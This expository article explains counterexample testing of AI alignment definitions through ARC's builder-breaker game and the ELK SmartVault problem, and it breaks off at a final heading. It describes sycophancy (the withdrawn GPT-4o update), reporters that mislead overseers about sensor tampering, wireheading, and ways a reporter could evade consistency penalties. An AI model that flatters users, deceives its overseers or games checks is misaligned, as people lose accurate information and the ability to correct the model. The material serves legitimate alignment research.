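# Testing definitions of AI alignment with counterexamples

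## What it is to test a definition with a counterexample

AI alignment is the aim of making artificial intelligence systems behave in line with human intentions or values. Researchers have proposed many definitions of it and many methods for achieving it. One way to test either is to look for a counterexample, a described case that meets the terms of the proposal but is still plainly a failure. The best-known form of this test in the field comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group. The report presents research as a game between a "builder", who proposes a way of training an AI system, and a "breaker", who looks for a case in which that method would fail.

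Researchers define AI alignment in many ways. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference, notes that the definitions are not all compatible and that much current work uses a short one, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) trace the disagreement to differences over what to align and what to align it with. Some researchers count a system as aligned when it reliably does the tasks that people set it. Others call it misaligned if its use makes an undesirable social trend worse. Still others are thinking of a powerful future system that might pursue harmful ends and escape human control. A counterexample to one of these definitions may not refute the others, so a critic has to know which wording they are testing.

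A definition of alignment is a statement that sorts AI systems, or their behaviour, into aligned and not aligned. A training scheme is a procedure that its proponents claim will produce a system with a wanted property. For example, "A system is aligned if it never deceives its users" is a definition, while "Reward the system whenever a panel judges its answer honest" is a training scheme. Someone might have a perfect definition of honesty and no idea how to train for it. Großmann (2026) separates the two problems in this way in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He argues that nobody has settled what AI systems should be aligned with and, separately, that even with a settled target, no one can generally guarantee that a system will meet it across open-ended conditions of use.

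A critic can refute a definition by describing a bad system that meets it, without explaining how anyone would come to build that system. To refute a scheme, however, the critic must describe how people could follow it faithfully and still end up with a bad system.

### The plucked chicken

An example from ancient Athens shows all the parts of the test. In Plato's *Statesman*, a speaker suggests a short way to define a king, the herdsman of human beings. He divides land animals into four-footed and two-footed, then divides the two-footed by feathers, since only birds share that class with man. Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (R. D. Hicks's edition of 1925), reports that Plato defined man as a featherless, two-footed animal and was applauded. Another Diogenes, the Cynic philosopher, plucked a fowl, carried it into the lecture-room and announced, "Here is Plato's man." The words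 "having broad nails" were then added to the definition.

The biographer wrote centuries after the event and the story may not be true, but the logic holds either way. Diogenes needed the bird to meet the terms of the definition, which anyone could check by counting its legs and looking for feathers. He also needed the audience to agree that a chicken is not a man. This second judgement is the verdict, meaning the judgement that a described case is or is not a failure of the definition. The demonstration worked because nobody in the room would have disputed the verdict. If half the audience had been willing to call a plucked chicken human, Diogenes would have started an argument about chickens without refuting the definition.

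Plato's defenders could have replied that "featherless" meant featherless by nature, and that Diogenes had cheated by making his example himself. That would have been a better repair than the clause about nails, which excludes this bird but admits one whose claws somebody has filed flat. But the reply would have overlooked that Plato's wording correctly sorted the animals an Athenian was likely to meet, and failed on an animal somebody had prepared to fit it. Definitions of alignment face this second kind of case all the time, because training an AI system is a search for something that fits a stated measure.

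### The flatterer

Take the definition "an assistant is aligned if its users approve of its answers". Now imagine an assistant that praises every business plan, confirms every suspicion and agrees with whatever the user already believes. Its users are delighted. It meets the definition, and it leaves them worse informed and more likely to come to harm, which few people would accept as success. (The Cynic held a view on this as well. Asked which creature has the worst bite, he answered that among tame ones it was the flatterer.)

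Something close to this case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode explains that a sycophantic model exploits quirks in the people judging its answers to look better without being better. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives the details. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and its standard evaluations mostly looked good, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt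 slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The released model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

This counterexample is open to two objections. First, OpenAI never proposed approval as a definition of alignment. The clicks were one signal among several, and in its early assessment OpenAI blamed a combination of changes. Second, the approval did not last. The rollout finished on a Friday, OpenAI could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and it began to restore the old version on Monday. A defender of the definition could therefore argue that users at large did not approve, so the update never met the definition. The definition could naturally be amended to require approval over a longer period, and OpenAI did promise to give more weight to long-term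 satisfaction. But like the clause about broad nails, this amendment would exclude one counterexample and admit others, since a flatterer whom users never see through would still meet the definition.

The undetected flatterer, though imaginary, is the case that refutes the definition. The real episode makes that case hard to dismiss as far-fetched, since real users comparing answers did favour a flatterer for a while. It also shows that the verdict has to rest on a standard besides popularity. OpenAI could call a popular update a failure only because it also had its testers' unease and its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy.

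The same idea can serve as a training scheme in which developers reward the assistant when users approve. Explaining how that could go wrong requires three terms from machine learning. Training data are the examples from which a model learns, in this case questions and answers with users' ratings. Loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on those examples, and training consists of many small adjustments that reduce it. OpenAI describes the same process in terms of reward, where the model writes responses, the developers score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Generalisation is how a trained model applies what it has learned to inputs that were not among the examples.

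Suppose users know the answer to every training question and are happy to hear it. An honest assistant and a flatterer would answer these questions identically and have the same loss, so nothing in the data favours the honest one. Their answers differ only later, when the pleasing answer is false and the user cannot tell. Christiano and colleagues build their main counterexample on this pattern, and add that it is not obvious which of two such models the training would find. Abram Demski generalises the point in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. Feedback that fits the lesson the trainers intend also fits a system that has learned to predict the feedback process itself, and that may go on to manipulate it. Demski claims only that feedback cannot rule out such a system, not that one will arise, but this is enough for a counterexample.

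### Four ways a definition can fail

A counterexample can also show that a definition excludes a good system, rather than admitting a bad one like the flatterer. An assistant that tells its user to see a doctor about a lump, or that their restaurant will lose money, may get many thumbs-down ratings, and the approval test would class it as misaligned. (Plato's wording has the same defect, since it excludes a man who has lost a leg.) Großmann imagines that in 2000 an AI system had invented the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Given what people knew then, the invention might reasonably have counted as aligned behaviour. If Transformers later contributed to some severe harm to society, a definition that judged systems by their eventual consequences would reclassify the inventor as misaligned years afterwards, even though nothing about it had changed.

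Some definitions fail because they put every system in the same category. Part of one definition that Jha and colleagues collect is that a system is misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the maximally competent ones in at least one respect. As a yes-or-no test, this makes every existing system misaligned, and probably every future one. The phrase "insofar as" suggests that misalignment comes in degrees, but then the definition only ranks systems by competence, and someone must separately decide where to draw the line between aligned and misaligned. The opposite error is also easy to make. If "aligned" means "behaves in the way its training made it behave", every trained system is aligned, including the flatterer.

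In the remaining kind of failure, informed people apply the definition to a fully described case and cannot agree on a verdict. "Behaves as intended" is an example. Großmann points out that an intention may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. The developers of the withdrawn GPT-4o update meant it to learn from users' clicks, which it did, but they did not mean it to encourage rash decisions. A user who asked for an opinion on a poem may have hoped for praise, the truth, or both. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the update and still disagree about whether it behaved as intended, because they have different intentions in mind. Großmann also argues that unless somebody settles the relevant intention independently of the outcome, people can call almost any harm "unintended" after the fact, and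 misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation.

A definition of this kind is unusable, which is a different fault from being false. To show that a definition is false, a critic needs a case that clearly meets its terms and is clearly a failure. With "behaves as intended", the critic cannot establish such a case, because a defender can always hear the case first and then choose a sense in which the flatterer was not behaving as intended. That the definition survives such attacks is therefore no evidence that it is right. A definition is usable if informed people who apply it to the same described case reach the same verdict. A usable definition may well be false. "Featherless biped" was usable as a definition of a human, so one plucked chicken, which clearly fits the definition and is clearly not human, was enough to refute it.

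Longer and more careful documents have the same problem. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which three leading AI models judged whether responses complied with a published specification of model behaviour. The models agreed only moderately, and an examination of their disagreements showed that they had interpreted the principles and their wording in fundamentally different ways. The judges were language models, so this is indirect evidence about people. It suggests that judges can reach different verdicts because of the text, even when they all have the same facts.

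Someone who proposes a false definition can amend or abandon it, but an unusable definition needs more precise wording before anyone can tell whether it is false. Großmann proposes specifying the intention, or other target, in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time. For example, people can check the claim "The update behaved as its developers had specified in writing before the launch", so a breaker can look for counterexamples to it. Looking for a counterexample also helps to identify which terms are too vague. Demski recommends playing builder and breaker until a vague but plausible plan emerges, and then asking which terms need a stricter definition before anyone can judge the plan.

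### Where the method comes from

Demski thinks the exchange between builder and breaker is, to an extent, the ordinary method of philosophy, and the chicken example supports him. Within AI safety, Christiano and colleagues at ARC name two forerunners. The first is *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, on the website Arbital, which they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and date to 2015. *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* argues that an AI might behave well up to some threshold of ability and worse beyond it. In some cases the AI would not have planned this beforehand, so even a full view of its earlier thinking would give no warning, and people must therefore work out such failures in advance. The second is Christiano's 2021 post "My research methodology", in which he alternates between thinking up an algorithm and telling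 a plausible story of how it fails. Christiano and colleagues regard that procedure as essentially the same as theirs. They list three differences from Yudkowsky. They care more about the day-to-day process of research than about the underlying philosophy, they are more open to "weird" counterexamples, meaning plausible but unlikely ones, and they do not claim that the method is necessary for aligning powerful AI. They see its role as closer to that of proof in a theoretical field or experiment in an empirical one.

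## How the builder-breaker game works, with the SmartVault example

Christiano and colleagues divide each round of the game into five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training scheme.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, meaning a hypothetical situation in which the scheme might fail.
3. The builder describes the system that they hope the training will produce in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a bad system that the same training could produce instead.
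5. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is implausible. They can ask for more details and look for a contradiction among them, or argue that the training would produce the good system after all.

If the builder wins this argument, the breaker has to find another test case for the same scheme. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new scheme. In practice, ARC often first returns only to the third step, where the builder can revise the description of the good system, perhaps by borrowing an idea from the breaker's bad one.

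The search can end in two ways. The players may find a scheme that appears to work on paper, because they have tried hard to think of a counterexample and failed. They can then start testing it in practice. Or they may find a test case that defeats every scheme they can think of and makes them doubt that the problem has a solution.

The players rarely write out a complete algorithm. They usually start with a broad idea that could lead to many different schemes, such as "maybe we could label only the examples we are confident about". The breaker first looks for a failure story that defeats all of these schemes. If the breaker can't think of one, the builder fills in more details, which makes the breaker's job easier by giving them particular features to attack. Failure stories can also be vague, as long as the breaker could make them more precise if asked. Christiano and colleagues compare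 this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because they expect they could formalise it. If they can't make a vague counterexample precise, they take it as a sign that they have trusted their intuitions too far.

### The SmartVault

ARC plays the game on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows, including what its human evaluators cannot see. The running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has a camera and many other sensors, as well as many locks, motors and other devices that act on the room. The owner does not know how to operate these devices in the right combinations, so an AI system does it.

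The main part of the system is a model called the predictor. Given what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch some of these predicted videos and rate them, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video has a high rating. The owner may not be able to follow the actions, but can at least see from the video whether the diamond stays on its pedestal.

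Some sequences of actions would swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or make the camera keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten post that retells the problem for general readers, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. These plans produce excellent videos, so the search may well select one. The owner could install more cameras and sensors. ARC thinks that would be sensible but does not want to rely on them, because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat any set of sensors, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a dangerous position.

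ARC's alternative relies on the predictor having represented the tampering somehow, because it must have done so to forecast correctly that the camera would show a diamond after the theft. In this loose sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. The designers can attach a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. If the owner asks "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and the reporter answers "No", the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work. The difficulty is training a reporter that gives this answer.

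### Two reporters with the same loss

The breaker has to say something about how the predictor works in order to describe what a reporter might do. ARC's test case assumes that the predictor uses a Bayes net, which is a network of facts that might be true of a situation and the ways they influence each other. Each fact is a node with several possible values. For example, the node for the camera might have the values "working" and "faulty". Arrows run from each node to the ones it influences, and the net gives the probability of each value of a node for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Given the values of some nodes, such as those for the first part of the video and the vault's actions, a model can calculate the probability of each value of every other node. This calculation, called inference, can be very difficult because the model has to work backwards from observations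 to the best explanation.

ARC also assumes that people reason about the vault with their own Bayes net, whose nodes differ from the predictor's. A person might have a node for the diamond's location, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a node for every point in space, whose value represents what is there. A good reporter could search these points for the diamond and work out which of the human descriptions fits. The builder hopes for a reporter that converts the predictor's values into human terms in this way, which ARC calls the direct translator.

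The breaker's bad system is called the human simulator. It ignores nearly everything the predictor has worked out and uses only the video and the actions to calculate what a person would believe after seeing them. If a thief has taped a photograph over the lens and the actions don't reveal this, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

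The builder first proposes training the reporter only on easy questions. A weak AI runs the vault during training, so people can follow everything that happens, and any tampering with the sensors is obvious. The builder hopes that a reporter trained to answer correctly in these situations will also do so in ones people cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already models what is happening and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to translate that model into an answer.

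Some notation shows why it might not work. For any situation x, let T(x) be the true answer to a question, as far as the predictor knows it, and let H(x) be the answer a person would give after seeing the video and the actions. The direct translator outputs T(x) and the human simulator outputs H(x). Because people supply the answers in the training data, H(x) always has the lowest loss. If the training data contain no errors, H(x) equals T(x) in every training example, so the two reporters have the same loss. Like the honest assistant and the flatterer, they give different answers only outside the training data, in situations where the evidence would fool a person, and this is enough for the breaker to win the round.

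Errors in the data make the builder's task harder. If a person mislabels one example, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and the direct translator does not, so the human simulator gets the lower loss. ARC mostly sets this problem aside because it sees several ways to reduce it. For example, designers could count an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better, or they could recheck the few examples that have an unusual influence on the reporter. A scheme that favoured the direct translator on perfect data would also tolerate a few errors.

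The test case assumes that the predictor is one tidy Bayes net, which no real model is. Christiano and colleagues accept this, and expect a real predictor to be a messy combination of shortcuts, logical deductions and different models for different situations. But they think such a predictor would probably still do something like inference in a Bayes net some of the time, and they see no reason why an honest reporter should be harder to train for a simple predictor than for a messy one. They also report trying other simple test cases and finding similar counterexamples in each. A builder can still name a property of real models that the Bayes net leaves out and that would make the scheme work. The breaker would then have to find a test case that includes that property.

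After losing the first round, the builder can change the training data or add a penalty to the loss. ARC tries three changes to the data and five penalties:

| The builder's proposal | Bad reporter that it stops | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Train on easy questions only | One that answers easy questions wrongly | The human simulator answers all the easy questions correctly |
| The person operating the vault supplies the answers | One that simulates an onlooker fooled by the operator | The reporter simulates someone who thinks of every trick a person could use |
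| AI assistants teach the operator new science | One that simulates a person with today's knowledge | Teaching people all that the predictor has learned takes too much computation |
| People adopt the Bayes net that predicts best | One that simulates a person who knows less than the predictor | The best net has no node for "diamond" |
| Penalise complexity | A simulator more complex than the translator | The predictor is so large that translating it is more complex than simulating a person |
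| Penalise computation time | A simulator slower than the translator | The training questions need little human-style reasoning |
| Penalise dependence on late variables | A simulator that waits for the predicted video | The robber tampers with the camera before committing to the theft |
| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | A simulator that works with any predictor | The simulator first checks that it has the expected predictor |
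| Penalise inconsistent answers across inputs | A simulator that treats each input separately | The simulator adjusts its answers so that they look consistent |

### Changing the data

The human simulator survives the first round because the training data contain nothing that would fool a person. The builder therefore suggests having a trusted person operate the vault, try to deceive onlookers, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and bases a plan on number 9. An onlooker thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is working properly. A reporter that simulates the onlooker gets this example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

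The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a more careful person, one who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter still reasons with the human Bayes net, but as thoroughly as it can. It would get a training example wrong only if the predictor had also missed the operator's trick, because a predictor that correctly forecasts a normal-looking video must have accounted for weakness 9. If the predictor missed the trick, the direct translator would get the example wrong too, so the two reporters again have the same loss. Their answers differ later, when the vault's AI exploits some fact about transistors that nobody knows, which corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The direct translator reports the tampering, but the other reporter does not, because even very careful reasoning with human concepts would not reveal it.

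If the gap lies in what people know, AI assistants might help them learn more. The builder proposes using assistants to speed up what ARC calls "doing science", which covers all the ordinary ways people improve their picture of the world, from reading books to running experiments. Making the assistants trustworthy is an unsolved problem, but researchers have proposed methods that break a task into pieces small enough for people to check, and ARC assumes for the sake of argument that these methods work. The operator could then learn about the transistors, stage an attack that uses them, and label it correctly. The simulation of a careful but uninformed person would fail on that example.

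The breaker replies that the available computation could run out before people have learned everything the predictor knows. ARC wants a scheme that uses only a little more computation than training the vault's AI without any safeguards, because it wants to remove the economic incentive to take the risky option. But the predictor learns by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that reduce its loss, whereas people learn through arguments, observations and experiments. There is no particular reason why both methods should need the same effort to acquire a given piece of knowledge. ARC's example is a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes into which proteins fold. Training a model that could also explain to people why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation. In that case, a reporter that simulated the best-informed person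 possible with the available computation would have a perfect score in training, but would miss any tampering that relied on knowledge only the predictor had.

Christiano and colleagues admit that this counterexample rests on a claim that is only superficially plausible. A builder might be able to show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. ARC does not see how to argue for this, or how to find a contradiction if the breaker answers "no" every time the builder asks whether people could have learned a particular fact. Under the rules, the breaker therefore wins. However, nobody has shown that the gap in efficiency exists, and a builder with evidence about what people can learn, and how efficiently, could reopen the round.

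The last change to the data avoids the slow process of science. In a speculative method called imitative generalisation, a computer searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people make the best predictions, taking into account how likely people think the change is to be true. The operator then uses the improved net to run the vault and answer questions. If the search is as efficient as the predictor's training, people should end up with a picture of the world as good as the predictor's.

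The builder hopes that the improved net will add facts about transistors and leave the nodes for "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. The breaker points out that the net that predicts best may not contain those nodes. Someone using it could predict every pixel of the video without being able to tell whether the diamond was in the room. ARC calls this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to describe the world. The net might also keep a node labelled "diamond" but change what it stands for, which would be even worse if nobody noticed.

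The simplest examples of ontology mismatch come from physics. People think in terms of solid objects, but an AI might represent the world only as atoms. ARC considers such examples useful but not very likely. An AI might instead predict the course of a society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs. ARC worries most about a messy difference that people would have no words for. It notes that researchers who looked inside the large language models of the time could recognise some of the calculations but could not recognise many others.

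Even then, people could study the predictor's Bayes net. ARC imagines that aliens who are simulating our universe give us their program and a way to watch ourselves in it. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules unaided, but matching its parts to familiar objects might take only a few years, because the right match would be obvious once somebody had found it. However, ARC wants an approach that works for any net the breaker might propose, and it cannot explain how people would recognise the right match in every case. If the designers trained a reporter to find the match, they might get a human simulator, which is the problem they started with. ARC concludes that better data will not be enough, and that the training itself must somehow favour the direct translator over other reporters with the same loss.

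### Adding a penalty

Machine-learning researchers often add a second term to the loss, so that training reduces the sum

loss on the answers + λ × penalty

where the number λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts. In ARC's test case the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss on the answers, so whichever has the smaller penalty has the smaller total. The builder therefore has to find some measurable feature on which the human simulator always does worse.

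#### Complexity

Complexity seems a good candidate. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, including all the connections between their concepts, while a direct translator needs only a rule for finding each concept in the predictor. The builder therefore expects the translator to be simpler, especially if the designers train a separate reporter for each narrow type of question.

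The breaker makes the predictor larger. The human simulator's complexity stays the same because it depends only on the human Bayes net, but the rules for translation may become more complicated. ARC gives a detailed example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. To recognise an object, the direct translator must contain its exact pattern of cells, and the length of this description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only the rules people expect objects to follow, and these grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is the simpler reporter and receives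 the smaller penalty.

For a real vault, ARC imagines adding more and more layers between the human and machine descriptions, from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example "isn't particularly realistic", and that nobody could extend it indefinitely because the physical world has finite complexity. They think other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect. The Game of Life calculation shows that translation can be more complex than simulation in a world designed for the purpose, but it does not show whether this is true of any model people are likely to train.

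#### Computation time

The builder might instead penalise slow reporters. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so the direct translator can look up the answer, while the human simulator has to run inference over a person's whole model of the scene. Enlarging the predictor is a less effective reply for the breaker here. The direct translator would certainly be slower with ten trillion nodes to consult, but it can reuse the predictor's inference, and the amount of computation this saves may grow with the predictor.

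The breaker wins only if the reasoning needed in training is fairly easy for the human simulator. Some inference problems are extremely hard, such as working out what an encrypted message says, but the predictor probably couldn't solve them either, and then the direct translator would do no better than the human simulator. The builder needs questions that are hard for anyone reasoning in human terms but easy for a reporter that can read the predictor. ARC cannot rule out a clever set of such questions, and says this counterexample "offers much more hope" for the builder than the earlier ones. ARC would even accept a partial success, in which the fastest reporter used direct translation as one of its methods and cheated in other ways, because researchers might be able to extract the translation from it.

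#### Late variables

A predictor that computes things in order forecasts the video last. The direct translator shouldn't need this forecast, because it can read the earlier nodes about the diamond, but the human simulator can't start without it. The builder therefore penalises a reporter for all the computation that went into the values it reads. The penalty also has to cover the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the earliest values and repeating the predictor's computation itself.

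Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips in full view. The direct translator can answer "No, the diamond is not in the room" as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happens, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the viewer will notice anything.

In the breaker's counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and will steal the real one only if there is no chance of discovery. At the moment of tampering, it is still uncertain whether the robber will go through with the theft, but it is already certain that no viewer will believe the diamond is gone. A reporter could stop and answer "safe" as soon as it finds good reason to think that either the diamond will be safe or a person will believe it is. This reporter can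 often stop earlier than the direct translator, which has to wait for a reason to think the diamond really will be safe. If the shortcut ever saves time during training, the penalty favours it, and the reporter will declare the diamond safe just as the robber disables the camera.

Although the breaker wins this round, the reporter it wins with does more than simulate a person, since half of its stopping rule is about where the diamond really is. ARC thinks improved penalties could force the typical bad reporter to combine direct translation with other tricks, though it puts the chance below 50%. Researchers could then look for a way to remove the tricks and keep the translation.

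#### Many predictors

A direct translator is like a dictionary for one predictor. It might check whether the 38th and 187th nodes have the same value to tell whether the diamond is in the room, and this check would be meaningless in a predictor whose nodes stood for other things. A human simulator needs only the parts of the predictor that represent the video and the actions, so it would still give sensible answers if the designers changed the rest. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a translator of Chinese with a recording in Klingon. Someone who translates the Klingon as smoothly as the Chinese must be making it up. The builder's fourth penalty therefore applies to reporters that work well with many different predictors.

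The breaker supplies a human simulator that first compares the predictor with a stored description of the one it expects, and answers with nonsense if the two differ. This simulator works with only one predictor, so it avoids the penalty. The comparison can be quick, because a random spot check before each answer is enough. Storing the description makes the reporter more complex, so the builder could add a complexity penalty, but this helps little if the predictor is easy to describe. For example, a model of physics could contain an enormous number of atoms that all obey the same few laws. Its description would be short, but the model would still be large enough to defeat the penalties on complexity and time.

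A good predictor needs information about the world's starting conditions as well as its laws. Those conditions include the people in the world and all the predictor's information about their psychology, which is certainly not simple. ARC doubts that this complexity would save the scheme, but says the question is not completely settled.

#### Inconsistency

The last penalty compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose the same tampering occurs in two almost identical situations but is visible in only one of them. A reporter that mentions the tampering only when it is visible is probably simulating a person.

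Some inconsistencies show up only in the statistics. In ARC's example, a harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading one location in a computer's memory, helps with tampering. The predictor accounts for this. When the action occurs, it assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault really stopping the thief. A person notices the action but sees no significance in it, and puts both chances at 1%. The predictor therefore predicts that the diamond will look safe about 50% of the time, while a person would expect about 2%.

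The direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities, in which tampering and a successful defence are independent. The human simulator starts from the predictor's videos, half of which show a safe diamond, and explains each as a person would. A person considers the two events equally likely explanations for a safe diamond, so the human simulator reports each about 25% of the time. It almost never reports both together, because either one is enough to explain the video, whereas independent events at those rates would occur together about 6% of the time. A designer who saw this pattern could suspect that the reporter was inventing explanations to fit the video, and could penalise it.

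The breaker has to show that a bad reporter could avoid suspicion with little computation. The reporter could start with the human simulator's answers, search for groups of facts whose correlations would look wrong, and adjust the answers to correct them. Most of this work depends only on the human Bayes net, so it would take trivial computation compared with running a very large predictor. But the reporter also needs to know whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance of the diamond looking safe, and finding this out seems to require running the predictor many times. ARC suggests that the reporter could use a model of intermediate size instead. If the predictor were a trillion times as large as the human net, a model only twice as large as the human net might be enough to find the same errors, with almost no added computation.

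ARC says that this argument is "very far from watertight" and thinks some consistency check may well exist that gives the direct translator a large advantage. It draws an analogy with a result in computer science about provers, powerful but untrustworthy parties who try to convince a weak examiner of something. If two provers cannot communicate, each has to give answers that fit with the other's without knowing what the other was asked, so the examiner can check far more of their claims than those of a single prover. Similarly, a reporter that does not know which other inputs the designers will compare might find honesty the easiest policy. But people's beliefs about the world contain real errors, and a cheating reporter that adjusts its answers to match them can look more consistent than an honest one. Christiano and colleagues have "very little idea" whether this rules out the whole approach.

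#### Using proposals that lost

The breaker wins all nine rounds, but ARC would still use many of the defeated proposals if it were given a powerful AI with little time to prepare. It would train many reporters with different data and combinations of penalties, and treat an action as problematic if even one reported tampering. ARC reasons that a failing reporter will probably give the answer a person would have given, so a worrying answer from a single reporter deserves attention. This reasoning would not hold if the designers had trained any of the reporters to give worrying answers or to disagree for the sake of it.

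### A round with a stranger

ARC also invited other people to play, including through a contest that drew 197 proposals, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*. An informal round in the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the ELK report, shows how the fifth step can go when the builder and the breaker are different people.

The builder in this exchange proposed a way to measure the distance between a state of the world as the machine represents it and a state as a person represents it. Two states are close if they lead to similar predictions about what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. Designers could then rely on human judgement for machine states close to some human state, and treat all others with suspicion. Another commenter, acting as the breaker, described a case in which someone has connected the camera to a box that simulates what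 a person would expect to happen in a safe vault and displays the result. The predictions for this state are identical to those for a safe vault, so the distance is zero and the measure doesn't detect the tampering.

The builder replied that the vault's AI would have little reason to bring about this state. That state would earn no higher rating than a vault that really was safe, and real events could still expose the deception, since the box would hide genuine threats from the AI as well. The breaker answered that as tasks become more demanding, real success becomes harder to achieve but no harder to fake, so at some point faking it becomes the easier way to earn a good rating. The breaker did not believe this kind of proposal could work in the worst case, but was "not at all confident" about it.

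Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* uses the same method, giving one or two counterexamples to each of several outside proposals. It traces the proposals to two hopes. One is that an AI could help people design further sensors or experiments that would reveal the tampering. The other is that secret tampering will resemble open tampering, perhaps because both exploit the same unknown facts about physics.

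### The game as cooperation

ARC describes the game in terms of winning and losing, but Demski, in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, finds it more useful to think of the players as partners. Both want a plan that will reliably avoid catastrophe, and both are trying to find out which kinds of plan could work. The builder tries to keep them from discarding a plan that would work, while the breaker tries to keep them from accepting one that would fail.

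A cooperative breaker chooses useful counterexamples. Demski thinks a counterexample should target the central idea of a proposal and rule out as many similar proposals as possible. The human simulator is a good example, because some version of it threatens any scheme in which people teach a system by giving it feedback. ARC declines to use counterexamples such as a reporter that answers every question correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". This reporter would score perfectly on data from earlier years, but an ordinary penalty on complexity would probably eliminate it, and the builder would learn nothing about what is wrong with the scheme.

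The breaker does not have to predict what will happen, so they can argue either side of a question. Demski's example is wireheading, in which a system interferes with its own reward signal instead of doing its task. The same breaker could object to one plan because systems might wirehead, and to another plan that relies on wireheading because they might not.

Demski also distinguishes an "early game", in which both the plans and the objections are informal, from a "late game", in which both are formal. The type of objection shows how far a plan has progressed. If the breaker can offer only a minor technical objection to a rough sketch, this is good news for the builder, because a breaker who could refute the whole idea should have done so. The builder then works out the plan in more detail. Sometimes the breaker feels that an entire approach is hopeless but can find only small technical faults,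 which Demski thinks are still worth reporting. If the feeling is wrong, the builder can use the faults to improve the plan, and if it is right, such faults will rule out the versions of the plan one by one.

A commenter on Demski's post objected that the game leads researchers astray. Each time the breaker describes a speculative danger, the builder designs the next plan around it, and after enough rounds they are working on something strange and complicated that has little to do with the real problem. The commenter imagined a system that first learns to imitate people and is then rewarded for approaching a diamond. It might come to value diamonds or the reward process itself. If a breaker raises the second possibility, the builder may abandon simple training by reward instead of running experiments to find out which conditions lead to which result.

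Demski replied that the builder can answer the breaker with this argument. Demski said that a counterexample gives a first estimate of how promising an idea is, and that players who get stuck elsewhere should return to ideas they had put aside. If they treat every counterexample as a final refutation, Demski suspects the problem is how they are playing. This is a fair defence of the rules, but it depends on players remembering to go back, and a builder who has just lost a round is under pressure to propose something new. ARC did keep one such idea open. After recording a counterexample to the penalty on computation time, it listed the search for a better set of training questions as a subject for further research.

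## What makes a counterexample decisive

In the last step of a round, the builder can challenge the breaker's story. A counterexample is decisive when no reasonable challenge is left, which takes four things:

- The builder has fixed what the proposal claims, including the situations it covers and the cost it allows.
- Both players accept the test case as one the proposal has to handle.
- They can agree that the outcome is a failure without first settling the meaning of a disputed word.
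- The breaker can supply missing details when the builder asks for them.

Christiano and colleagues rely on all of these conditions, though they do not list them together. The plucked chicken did not quite meet the first, because Plato's definition left room to argue about what "featherless" meant.

### Fixing the claim

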